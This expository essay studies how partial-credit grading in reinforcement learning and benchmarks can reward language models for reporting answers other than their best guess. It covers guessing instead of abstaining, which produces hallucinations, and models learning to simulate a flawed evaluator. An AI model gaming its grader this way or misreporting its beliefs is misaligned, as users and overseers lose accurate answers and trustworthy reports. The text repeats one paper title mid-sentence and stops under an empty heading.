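# When rewarding nearly correct answers gives a model a reason to misreport its beliefs

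## Beliefs, reports and rewards

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by grading their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. Some graders accept only the correct answer, but many give partial credit, for instance for a number close to the right one or for a summary that shares words with a reference text. Partial credit gives a model something to learn from when fully correct answers are rare. However, the answer with the highest expected score can then differ from the one the model treats as most likely to be true.

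Suppose a model must say which year a bridge opened. It gives 1890 a probability of 40%, and 1900 and 1910 30% each. The grader awards 1 point for the right year and deducts 0.05 points for each year of error, down to zero.

| Answer given | Points if the truth is 1890 (40%) | Points if 1900 (30%) | Points if 1910 (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1900 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
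| 1910 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |

The likeliest year is 1890, yet 1900 earns more, because it is never more than ten years out. No other year does better.

Four terms describe the case. The model's *belief* is the set of probabilities it in effect assigns to the possible true answers; write p(y) for the probability of answer y. Its *report*, r, is whatever it outputs for grading: here a year, elsewhere a paragraph or a percentage. The grader pays a reward R(r, y), which depends on the report and on the truth. The *expected reward* of a report is the average of R(r, y) over the possible truths, each weighted by its probability:

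E(r) = Σ p(y) · R(r, y), summed over all y.

The *best report* is the report r with the highest expected reward. In the bridge case, the model believes 1890 is the most likely answer, but the best report is 1900.

### How grading changes a model

Reinforcement learning on graded answers repeats the same steps for each question. The model produces several answers, with some randomness so they differ. A grader, which may be a short program or a second language model, scores each one. An update to the model's parameters then makes the answers that scored above the average more probable and the rest less probable.

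The update depends on the scores, not on the model's beliefs, but it still pushes the model towards the report that scores best. Imagine a thousand training questions that all leave the model in the same state as the bridge question, and suppose that its probabilities match the facts. The earliest date, which is the likeliest, is then right about 400 times. Always naming that date earns about 550 points, while always naming the middle date earns about 650, so the updates make the model more likely to name the middle date. This can happen even if the model doesn't represent the grader, plan around it or intend to mislead anyone.

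This claim describes the direction in which the reward pushes a model, but training may not move the model all the way. A model trained repeatedly on the same bridge question can learn the right year, and then its best report matches its belief. A model that never gives the middle date is never rewarded for it, so training doesn't push the model towards that answer. And if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, training follows how often answers are actually right, regardless of what the model's beliefs imply. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a trained model gives the report that the reward makes optimal.

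### What a model's belief is, and how researchers measure it

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that some philosophers look for an internal representation that functions as a belief, while others define belief by its correspondence to behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from interpretationism, a behavioural view on which a system has a belief if assuming that it is rational and has that belief predicts its actions well enough. This definition is enough for studying rewards, which requires a number that predicts what the model will say and do but no claim about whether the model is conscious.

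One way to get the number is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. For models fresh from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, there is good support for reading output probabilities this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning the model was well calibrated: options to which it gave 70% were right about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning weakened the match. That is a serious problem here, since a model that had fully learned the middle-date habit would answer 1900 every time, and a count would put its belief in 1900 at 100%. A wide spread of answers is hard to read as well. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a work on detecting made-up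 answers, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* 

takes incompatible answers to one question as a sign that no stable belief lies behind them.

A second way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a probability. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its own earlier answer and offers ten classes, from "No chance" (a probability below 0.1) to "Almost certain" (above 0.9). But stated probabilities can change for the wrong reasons. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) took the mean of five stated probabilities as a small model's belief, then presented the same evidence along with the costs of each kind of mistake. The costs don't affect how likely the event is, but small models changed their stated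 probabilities when the payoffs appeared, and often chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated.

A model's choices provide a third measure of its beliefs and a way to check the second, its stated probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout cases from four medical tasks. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate one, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected everything the model used to decide, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should not help predict who is ill. It did help in all 16 combinations of model setting and task. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% on average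 for Llama, and by a more modest 5 or 6% for the other, stronger models.

Passing such a test would not prove that a model is sincere. Yamin, Tang and colleagues describe a pass as closer to a failure to falsify the stated belief, and note that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass. The test could also miss unintentional misreporting instilled by training. If a model distorts its stated probabilities and its choices in the same way, an observer who sees only the outputs cannot tell it from a model that holds the distorted belief.

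Smolin and Wilder found more encouraging results for capable models. They gave each model 16 questions and decisions on each of 500 cases, drawn from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, and tested whether one inferred number per case could predict the responses. For the best models it could, and a single stated probability achieved over 90% of that predictive performance. Weaker models did worse, and their choices varied with the wording of equivalent problems. Beliefs also varied between runs of the same model. About half the variation in stated probabilities for a case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. So a belief measured in one run may differ from the belief behind an answer in another, and a gap between the two is weak evidence of misreporting unless the measurement allows for this variation.

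### When a report is a misreport

Whether 1900 is an honest answer to the bridge question depends on what the question asks. According to Friedl and colleagues, a question about an uncertain quantity may ask whether there is a value the model believes to be the true one, how probable it finds each value, what value it expects on average, or what its best guess is. The average for the bridge is 1899, a year to which the model gives no probability. Answering 1899 is honest if the question asks for the average, but answering either 1899 or 1900 is a misreport if it asks for the most likely year.

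A *misreport* is a report that differs from what the reader takes the question to be asking about the model's belief. It need not be intentional, so it need not be a lie. It can also be true. A model whose best guess is 1890 misreports that guess if it answers 1900, even if 1900 is correct. If it answers 1890 and is wrong, it has made an honest mistake. Most people who ask when a bridge opened and hear a single year will take it as a best guess, so the grader's choice of formula matters to them even if they never see it.

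### Rewards for a stated probability

For some quantities, there is a reward that *elicits* the quantity, meaning that reporting it truthfully is the best report for every belief in a stated class. The best-known examples elicit probabilities, but the obvious reward, a payment equal to the probability reported for the outcome that occurs, does not. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a weather forecaster paid this way who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. She earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 on average if she reports these probabilities, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

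A *proper scoring rule* is a reward for a stated probability under which no report beats the true belief; it is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The standard example is the Brier score, or quadratic score. For a single event, such as rain tomorrow, let q be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R(q, y) = 1 − (q − y)².

Suppose the forecaster believes that rain has a probability of 0.7. If she says 0.7, she earns 0.91 when it rains and 0.51 when it stays dry, an average of 0.79. Claiming certainty earns 1 or 0, an average of 0.70, and a noncommittal 0.5 earns 0.75 either way. In general, for a true belief p,

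E(q) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The forecaster's report affects only the last term, so reporting a value other than p worsens the expected score by exactly the square of the difference. Whatever p is, the forecaster therefore does best only by reporting it honestly.

If the forecaster names an amount of rain and the same squared penalty applies to her error, her best report is the amount she expects on average. Squared error therefore rewards an honest answer when she is asked for that average, but can reward a misreport when she is asked for a different quantity.

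### What right-or-wrong grading does

*Exact-match reward* gives full credit for the correct answer and none for any other. The expected reward of an answer is the probability that it is correct, so the best report is the most probable answer. In the bridge case, the expected reward is 0.4 for 1890 and 0.3 for 1900. Exact-match reward is essentially the only kind that guarantees that the most probable answer is the best report for every belief.

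The best report leaves out the model's uncertainty. It is the same for a model that gives 1890 a probability of 40% and a model that gives it 99%. Saying "I don't know" scores zero, while a guess with any chance of being right scores more than zero on average. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes, under any grading that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for errors and abstentions. They compare the models to students in an exam, who do better to write "September 30" than "Sometime in autumn" when asked for a date. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

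Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes many fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. The comparison shows that accuracy can favour a model that guesses, but because the models differ in other ways, it does not establish that the metric caused o4-mini's guessing. Developers also use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a benchmark can encourage guessing even if it is never used as a training reward. Kalai and colleagues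 propose stating a penalty for errors, or credit for abstaining, in the question itself.

A guess under exact-match grading is still honest if the model is asked for its best guess, but it is a misreport if the model is asked to answer only if it knows.

### Rewarding truth, and what partial credit removes

Friedl and colleagues call an answer y honest if it is the model's best guess, meaning that, given everything the model has observed, it assigns no other value a higher probability than y. Developers usually cannot see those probabilities, so they cannot reward honesty directly. But they can reward true answers where they know the truth, and Friedl and colleagues argue that this is enough to make honesty optimal.

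Its example is a football referee who must rely on linesmen to call offside, and the linesmen are right 99% of the time. An infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. He earns the most on average by following the linesmen, which means saying what he believes is most likely. When they are wrong, his call is false, but he is still reporting his belief honestly.

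The paper's main theorem limits how far this applies. It concerns *latent* knowledge, meaning facts that the questioner cannot observe and an AI system may know. Consider a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the habit of saying whether the code is correct scores as well as the habit of saying what the engineer would conclude. The two habits give different answers on code whose flaws the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference between equally capable models may produce the second habit if the evaluator errs somewhere outside training, but they do not estimate how likely this is. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable model simulates the evaluator, under the theorem's assumptions.

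Both results depend on an evaluator who makes mistakes, but partial credit can give a model a reason to misreport its beliefs even when the evaluator makes none. The referee's incentive to be honest depended on wrong calls earning no reward. The grader of the bridge question has the right year and applies its formula correctly, but it also gives credit for wrong years, and more for some than for others. The model's best report therefore depends on where the wrong years fall relative to the years that might be right. Reporting 1900 can earn a higher expected reward than reporting 1890, even when the grading is perfect and the question was used in training.

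## How credit for near misses changes the best answer

The bridge calculation works for any question whose answers earn graded credit. Let s(a, y) be the credit, from 0 to 1, that answer a receives when the truth is y, with full credit for the truth itself. The expected reward of answer a, here called its *expected credit*, then splits in two:

E(a) = p(a) + Σ p(y) · s(a, y), summed over every y other than a.

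Here p(a) is the probability that the answer is exactly right, and the sum is the expected credit from cases where it is wrong. Exact-match reward sets the sum to zero. Most classifiers output their most probable label, which *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out is optimal only when every error carries the same penalty. Under partial credit, an answer also earns reward when the correct answer is close to it, so it can have a higher expected reward than a more probable answer with no likely alternatives nearby.

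### Clusters, gaps and vague answers

Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to 10 and 30% each to 20 and 21, and the grader gives full credit to any answer within 1 of the truth. Answering 10 earns an expected credit of 0.4. Answering 20 earns 0.6, because it gets full credit whether the truth is 20 or 21. The reward therefore favors an answer in the densest cluster of possibilities over the single most likely one.

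A model that answers 20 is exactly right 30% of the time, when it could have been exactly right 40% of the time. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding how many chairs to put out, but it matters a lot to someone looking for an apartment number. If the question had asked for a number that is probably within 1 of the truth, 20 would be an honest answer.

The best answer can even be one that the model is certain is wrong. Suppose the model believes there is a 51% chance that the truth is 0 and a 49% chance that it is 10, and an answer a earns credit of 1 − ((a − y)/10)² when the truth is y. Answering 0 earns full credit if the truth is 0 and nothing if it is 10, an average of 0.51. Answering 4.9 earns 0.7599 in the first case and 0.7399 in the second, an average of about 0.75, which is the highest possible. A reader who sees "4.9" will probably assume the model thinks the truth is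 near 5, when the model is sure it is either 0 or 10.

The same thing happens in speech recognition. Engineers usually judge recognisers by word error, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the transcript. Imagine a recogniser that gives equal probability to "lend four boats", "send for boats" and "send four coats", and none to any other transcript. Each differs from the other two by two words, so choosing any of them produces 1.33 errors on average. "Send four boats" differs from all three by one word, so it always produces exactly one error, even though the recogniser gives it zero probability. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney (2010), in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors in ASR*, note that such a transcript can be the best choice under word error. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding and System* gives another example, and warns that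 choosing transcripts this way risks tuning a system too closely to word error, which may be only a proxy for what its users care about.

If the grader gives credit for vague answers, a model's best answer may be a broader category rather than a different specific answer. Suppose a question asks for the species of a bird, and the grader gives 1 for the right species, 0.7 for naming only the right genus and nothing for a wrong species. A model that is sure of the genus should then name the species only if it is more than 70% confident in it. If it is 65% confident that the bird is a carrion crow, its best answer is "some kind of crow". *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) studies this choice for classifiers whose labels form a tree, where a broad category can serve as the answer. Its proofs compare each category with the broader one above it, given that the narrower answer scores better if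 it contains the truth and worse if it doesn't. The confidence needed to give the narrower answer therefore depends on the scores the grader assigns. If a wrong species from the right genus also earned 0.7, naming the most likely species would always give the higher expected score.

A vague answer is not always a misreport. The crow answer is true if the model has the genus right, and readers can see that it is vague. It misleads readers who asked for a best guess and conclude that the model has none.

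Giving full credit whenever the correct answer is on a list has a similar effect, because it rewards long lists. Dividing the credit by the number of answers removes the advantage, because a list's expected credit is then the average of its answers' probabilities, which cannot exceed the highest of them. A small deduction for each extra answer is not enough. If the deduction is 0.1, a model with the 40–30–30 belief earns 0.8 by listing all three numbers, but an average of only 0.4 by naming the most likely one.

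### What each measure of closeness elicits

For numerical answers, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) describes which feature of a belief each common measure of error rewards reporting. The last column below applies these results to the bridge question, where the model assigns a probability of 40% to 1890 and 30% each to 1900 and 1910.

| What the grader penalises | Best report | Bridge question |
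|---|---|---|
| Any error, equally | Most probable value | 1890 |
| Any error larger than a tolerance c | Midpoint of the likeliest interval of length 2c | 1895, if c is 5 years |
| Squared error | Mean | 1899 |
| Absolute error | Median | 1900 |

The same belief has four different best reports, depending on the grader. The grader in the original example used absolute error, so the middle date was the best report. If the grader instead gives full credit for any answer within five years, the best report is 1895. The model considers 1895 impossible, but that date is within five years of both 1890 and 1900, so reporting it earns full credit 70% of the time.

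The differences grow when a belief is lopsided. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset whose value is usually small and occasionally very large. If v is the average value that a well-informed forecaster expects the next day, the best forecast is v under squared error but 0.455v under absolute error. If the score divides the error by the forecast, the best forecast rises to 2.366v. If the score divides the error by the true value, as percentage error does, the best forecast is as close to zero as possible, because an underestimate can never be wrong by more than 100%, while an overestimate can be wrong by many hundreds of per cent. Even so, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting lists.

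These scores can also rank a less informed forecaster above a better informed one. In the simulation, a "statistician" knew exactly how the asset behaved and always reported the mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician had much better information but reported the mean, and the median is what minimizes expected absolute error.

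Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the scoring formula in advance, or naming the feature of their probability distribution they should report and choosing a formula that elicits it. Reinforcement learning conveys the formula to a model only indirectly, and doesn't convey it at all to the person who later reads the answer.

### A dispute over a survey of experts

People face the same problem when a question asks for a number without saying which feature of their belief to report. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, collects monthly forecasts about AI from experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. One question asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress", rather than "slow" or "moderate", best matched the general level of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*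 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) at first reported the experts' average reply as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that a share of panelists is not a probability, and that the best reply depends on how the organisers score it. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and who expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. Under squared error, the best reply is the mean, 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36% (titotal gives 35%). Under absolute error it is the median, 20%, since the expert thinks the lower share is the likelier one. Neither number is the expert's 23%, and 36% is a share that the expert does not expect to see in any case.

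Murphy and colleagues planned to score such estimates by squared error, and a footnote in their appendix states that reporting one's average belief is then best. The appendix also says that respondents get the best expected score by reporting "their true belief". When the answer is a single number, that phrase is ambiguous unless the question specifies the mean, the median or something else, and this question only asked for a percentage. titotal doubts that many respondents worked out an optimal reply during a long survey. At least one, a practised forecaster, admitted to misreading the question. So we can work out from the scoring formula which answer would have maximised a respondent's expected score, but not what respondents meant by their answers.

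The survey team corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the organisers can count panelists' choices and score forecasts against the count. Some evidence supports this approach. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to predict other forecasters' predictions, and found them as accurate as people rewarded by a proper scoring rule for predicting real outcomes. titotal replied that one number still mixes a view about AI with a view about the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that panelists will choose at random.

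A later wave of the survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), used a different form of question. It asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists (defined, roughly, as AI that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work). If the question about rapid progress had taken this form, the expert in titotal's example would have had reason to answer 23%, because a majority would choose "rapid" exactly when progress was rapid.

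### When partial credit does no harm

One safeguard is to keep the credit for wrong answers low. Suppose no wrong answer earns more than e, and let m be the most probable answer. Another answer, a, earns at most p(a) + e(1 − p(a)), while m earns at least p(m). So a can beat m only if

p(m) − p(a) < e(1 − p(a)).

The right-hand side is never more than e, so the best report's probability is within e of the top answer's. If wrong answers earn at most 0.1 and the likeliest answer has a probability of 40%, only an answer with a probability above one third can replace it as the best report. With the same 0.1 limit, an answer that the model considers impossible can be the best report only if every possible answer has a probability below 10%.

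The condition is cautious because it ignores whatever m earns when it is wrong. In the bridge case, let an error of ten years earn c and an error of twenty years earn nothing. Answering 1890 then earns 0.4 + 0.3c, and answering 1900 earns 0.3 + 0.7c, so 1900 wins only if c is above 0.25. The original grader set c at 0.5, so 1900 won. The condition would already have indicated a problem at about 0.14. Lowering the credit also weakens the signal that made partial credit attractive for training. And if two answers are almost equally likely, even a little credit can put the less likely one ahead.

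Another safeguard depends on how confident the model is. Suppose the credit is 1 − d(a, y), where d is a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality: going directly from one answer to another is never longer than going by way of a third. Then any answer m with a probability above one half is the best report. To see why, compare it with another answer, a. If m is true, switching to a loses d(m, a). If something else is true, switching gains at most d(m, a), because of the triangle inequality. Therefore

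E(m) − E(a) ≥ p(m) · d(m, a) − (1 − p(m)) · d(m, a) = (2p(m) − 1) · d(m, a),

which is positive whenever p(m) is above one half.

Versions of this result are decades old. In *A Localization Theorem for Optimal Facility Placement* (1970), Goldman and Witzgall showed that a region with at least half of the customers contains a best site for a facility, provided the region meets a further condition. In *Bayes risk minimization using metric loss functions* (2005), Schlüter, Scharrenbach and colleagues derived the one-half rule for choosing transcripts in speech recognition. The result also applies to the bridge grader's formula, even though its credit stops falling once it reaches zero. If the model were more than 50% sure of 1890, its best report would be 1890.

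The rule doesn't apply to squared distance, which breaks the triangle inequality. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, the penalty between 0 and 10 is 1, but the penalties between 0 and 5 and between 5 and 10 add up to only 0.5. Moving slightly away from the most likely answer therefore lowers the score very little if that answer is right, and raises it much more if it is wrong. For the model that is 51% sure of 0, squared distance makes 4.9 a better answer than 0, whereas with ordinary distance, 1 − |a − y|/10, it would earn 0.51 by saying 0 and only about 0.50 by saying 4.9.

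If a model gives 0 a probability of p and 10 the rest, its best report under squared error is 10(1 − p), so 0 is the best report only when the model is certain of it. Even at 99%, the best report is 0.1. But the gain from giving the best report instead of 0 shrinks quickly as p rises. It is (1 − p)² in expected credit, which is 0.24 at 51% and 0.0001 at 99%. The gain at 99% is probably too small for training to have much effect. If the grader accepts only whole numbers, 0 is the best report once p exceeds 95%.

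A tolerance window of 1 violates the triangle inequality more sharply, since two steps of 1 lose no credit but a single step of 2 loses all of it. If a model assigns 51% probability to 10 and 49% to 12, and the grader accepts any answer within 1 of the correct one, answering 11 always earns full credit, while answering 10 earns 0.51 on average.

The shape of a belief can make all these formulas safe. If a belief about a number has a single peak and falls away symmetrically on both sides, its mean, median and most probable value coincide. Gneiting cites a 1969 result by the economist Clive Granger, which implies that the peak is then a best report under any penalty that depends only on the size of the error and grows with it. The bridge belief doesn't have this shape because its most probable date is at one end.

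Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney measured how often the one-half rule applies in speech recognition. They tested recordings from three collections, using the recognisers' own probabilities for up to 10,000 candidate transcripts per segment. On an easy collection of *Wall Street Journal* material, with segments averaging 16 words, the most likely transcript had a probability of at least one half in about 77% of segments. On speeches from the European Parliament, the figure was 29% in Spanish, where segments averaged 37 words, and 16% in English, where they averaged 39. Longer answers make the exact wording less certain, so a model writing whole paragraphs would rarely give any single answer a probability of at least one half.

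Even so, when Schlüter and colleagues selected transcripts for low word error instead of likelihood, they usually still chose the likeliest one. The two methods agreed on 96% of the *Wall Street Journal* segments, 79% of the Spanish ones and 74% of the English ones. Where they disagreed on the *Wall Street Journal* material, selecting for word error cut the error rate from 16.6% to 13.2%, but the rate for the whole collection fell only from 3.95% to 3.78%. *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* (2012) similarly found in simulations that selecting for the partial-credit measure brings considerable gains mainly when initial error rates are high. These systems calculated their best answers directly instead of learning them from a reward, so the figures show how often there is an incentive to change an answer, but not how often training would lead a model to change it.

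## Why only all-or-nothing grading elicits the most probable answer

Each of these safeguards covers only some beliefs, or limits the damage without preventing it. A developer might hope for a better table of partial credits, one that makes the most probable answer the best report whatever the model believes. No such table exists. Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proved that when the possible answers form a finite list, only one kind of reward does this:

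R(r, y) = c(y) + k if r = y, and c(y) otherwise.

Here k is a positive constant, and c(y) depends only on the truth. Since c(y) adds the same amount to every answer's score, it can't affect which answer is best. It also cancels out in training that compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. The rest of the score is exact-match reward scaled by k.

Partial credit, however small, makes a less probable answer the best one to report for some beliefs that are close to a tie. Suppose a question asks which city hosted a conference, and the grader gives 1 for the right city and 0.1 for another city in the right country. A model gives Lyon 36%, Porto 34% and Lisbon 30%. Answering Lyon scores 0.36 on average, but answering Porto scores 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.37. Halving the credit to 0.05 makes Lyon the best answer again, because Porto then scores only 0.355. But if the model's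 probabilities were 35.5%, 34.5% and 30%, Porto would still score higher even with the halved credit, by 0.36 to 0.355.

### The proof

The proof shows that a designer can't offset Porto's advantage by giving Lyon a little more credit somewhere else. Let a and b be any two answers and y a third. Suppose the model gives a and b probability q each and y the remaining 1 − 2q, with q between 1/3 and 1/2, so that no answer is more probable than a or b.

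The two answers must then have the same expected reward. If a earned more than b, it would still earn more after a tiny shift of probability from a to b, because expected reward changes smoothly with the probabilities. But b would now be the most probable answer, and it would not be the best report. So, for every q in the range,

q[R(a, a) − R(b, a)] + q[R(a, b) − R(b, b)] + (1 − 2q)[R(a, y) − R(b, y)] = 0.

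At q = 1/2, the answer y is impossible and the last term vanishes, so the first two brackets add up to zero. Neither bracket contains q, so they add up to zero for every q. At q = 1/3, that leaves only a third of the last bracket, which must therefore be zero too. This means a and b earn the same when the truth is y. Since a and b could be any two wrong answers, all wrong answers earn the same amount, c(y), when the truth is y.

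The equation at q = 1/2 now becomes R(a, a) − c(a) = R(b, b) − c(b), so the bonus for being right is the same constant k whichever answer is right. It must be positive, or a model that was certain of a would have no reason to report a. Conversely, any reward of this form gives a report r an expected reward of k · p(r) plus an amount that doesn't depend on r, so reporting the most probable answer always maximizes expected reward.

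Giving every correct answer the same bonus matters even when there are only two answers and no near misses. Gneiting's formula for that case implies that if missing an illness is penalized three times as heavily as a false alarm, the best report is "ill" once the probability of illness reaches 25%.

Beliefs about whether tomorrow will bring sun, rain or snow form a triangle, with certainty of each outcome at a corner. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) explains that a reward divides this triangle into cells of beliefs that share a best report. When the best report is always the most probable answer, each belief belongs to the nearest corner, and the borders run straight from the middle of each side to the centre. The proof follows one of these borders, where two answers tie for most probable with probability q each, from q = 1/2 at the side to q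 = 1/3 at the centre. Credit for a near miss tilts the border, which changes the best report for beliefs between the old line and the new one.

The list of possible answers can also be infinitely long, because the proof compares only three answers at a time. *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (2022) states the result for any countable set of outcomes, which would include all possible written answers. The grader must first define which texts count as the same answer. If "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" count as the same answer, exact-match reward elicits the most probable drug, whichever name the model uses.

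### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns rewards that elicit the most probable answer for every belief. It is compatible with the one-half rule for distances because the beliefs in its proof never give any answer more than 50%. A developer can also check particular beliefs. For whole-number distances such as word error, *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* derives conditions under which partial credit and exact match select the same answer. The time needed to check these conditions grows linearly with the number of candidate answers.

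The theorem also assumes that the report is one of the possible answers. If the model reports a probability for every answer, the developer can grade it with a proper scoring rule, and a reader can pick the answer with the highest probability. Gneiting therefore suggests that practitioners use classifiers that output probabilities. A fixed credit for "I don't know" is compatible with the theorem, because it affects whether the model answers, but the best answer is still the most probable one.

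The argument so far assumes that the grader knows the true answer, but sometimes it has only evidence. Suppose a drug's cure rate is 20%, 50% or 80%, and the grader sees whether treated patients recover but never learns the rate. A model that is certain that the rate is 50% and a model split evenly between 20% and 80% both give each patient a 50% chance of recovery. Any reward based on one patient's outcome therefore makes the same report best for both models, even though their most probable rates differ. One patient is enough to elicit the average rate, but *Elicitability* (2025) shows that eliciting the most probable value takes as much data as eliciting the whole distribution, which in this example means two patients.

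### Quantities on a continuous scale

Exact-match reward is useless for lengths, waiting times and other continuous quantities, because every exact value has zero probability of matching the truth. Statisticians describe a belief about such a quantity by its *density*, the probability per unit of the quantity around each value, and call the value with the highest density the *mode*. (For a list of answers, the mode is the most probable one.) In the earlier paper on point forecasts, Gneiting left open whether some other reward could elicit the mode. Heinrich (2014) proved in *The mode functional is not elicitable* that none can if the belief may have any density.

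Heinrich's proof relies on beliefs with a very tall peak that contains almost no probability. Suppose a model spreads almost all its probability over lengths between 0 and 10 metres, but puts one millionth on an interval a billionth of a metre wide at 50 metres. The density in that interval is 1,000 per metre, so the mode is 50 metres. If the interval moves to 70 metres, so does the mode. But an answer's expected reward weights each possible length by its probability, so if rewards are bounded, the interval hardly affects the expected reward.

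If the sliver's probability shrinks towards zero while its width shrinks even faster, it remains the highest point. The report 50 must stay the best throughout, so in the limit it does at least as well as any other report under the main belief alone. The same argument applies to 70 and every other value, so all reports earn the same under the main belief, whatever its shape. The reward therefore cannot single out that belief's mode.

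In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) question how much this matters in practice, because in most applications it is reasonable to assume a continuous density or a single peak. They then prove that no reward elicits the mode even if every belief has both properties.

The proof starts from a belief spread evenly between 0 and 10. If the density instead rises very slightly towards 2, its mode is 2, so a reward that elicits the mode must favour reporting 2. Likewise, if the density rises very slightly towards 8, the reward must favour reporting 8. As the slopes flatten, both beliefs approach the even one, so under the even belief, reporting 2 and reporting 8 must earn the same expected reward.

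This holds for a belief spread evenly over any interval that includes 2 and 8. If the two reports earn the same on average over the interval from 0 to 10 and also over the interval from 0 to 10.1, they earn the same on average between 10 and 10.1. The added strip can be as thin as we like, so the two reports earn the same for essentially every truth outside the range from 2 to 8.

The same reasoning applies to other pairs of reports when the truth is inside that range, so any two reports below the truth earn the same reward, as do any two above it. The reward can then depend only on whether the report is too low or too high. If a belief is spread evenly between 2 and 8, reporting 2 is always too low and reporting 8 is always too high, yet both must earn the same expected reward. The same is true of the ends of every other interval, so being too low and being too high must earn the same. The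 reward therefore doesn't depend on the report and can't elicit anything.

The finite proof works in the same way, using beliefs spread evenly over a and b and then over a, b and y. In the finite case, the reports still differ in the bonus for an exact match. On a continuous scale this bonus makes no difference because an exact match has zero probability. This proof is also consistent with the exception for symmetric beliefs with one peak, because its beliefs can peak far from the centre.

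### Computing the mode from other reports

Some quantities that no reward elicits directly, such as the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), can be calculated from other reports. A model can report the mean of a quantity and the mean of its square, each penalized by squared error. Subtracting the square of the first report from the second gives the variance. If the model believes 0 and 10 are equally likely, it reports 5 and 50, so the variance is 50 − 25 = 25.

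*On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2020) proves that no finite list of reported quantities is enough to compute the mode, provided each quantity is *identifiable*. A quantity is identifiable if there is a test that averages zero exactly when the report is right, as the error y − r does for the mean. Most familiar quantities, including means and quantiles, are identifiable. Without this condition, a single number with infinitely many digits could encode the entire distribution, and the mode could be computed from that number.

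The bridge dates illustrate the idea of the proof if we treat each date as a narrow bump in a density. Assigning the dates probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% gives a mean of 1899, and so does assigning them 35%, 40% and 25%. The mode is 1890 in the first case and 1900 in the second, so the mean alone doesn't determine the mode.

For a list of k reports, Dearborn and Frongillo start with a belief that has at least k + 2 separate bumps of nearly equal weight. Keeping the reports fixed puts k linear conditions on the weights. With the heaviest bump unchanged, at least k + 1 other weights can still vary, so some change to them meets all the conditions. Because the weights start close together, another bump can overtake the heaviest before any weight falls below zero. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the reports are the same as before but the mode has moved. A similar proof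 works for mixtures of bell curves. It doesn't seem to work for beliefs with a single peak, and they left that case open.

### Shrinking the tolerance

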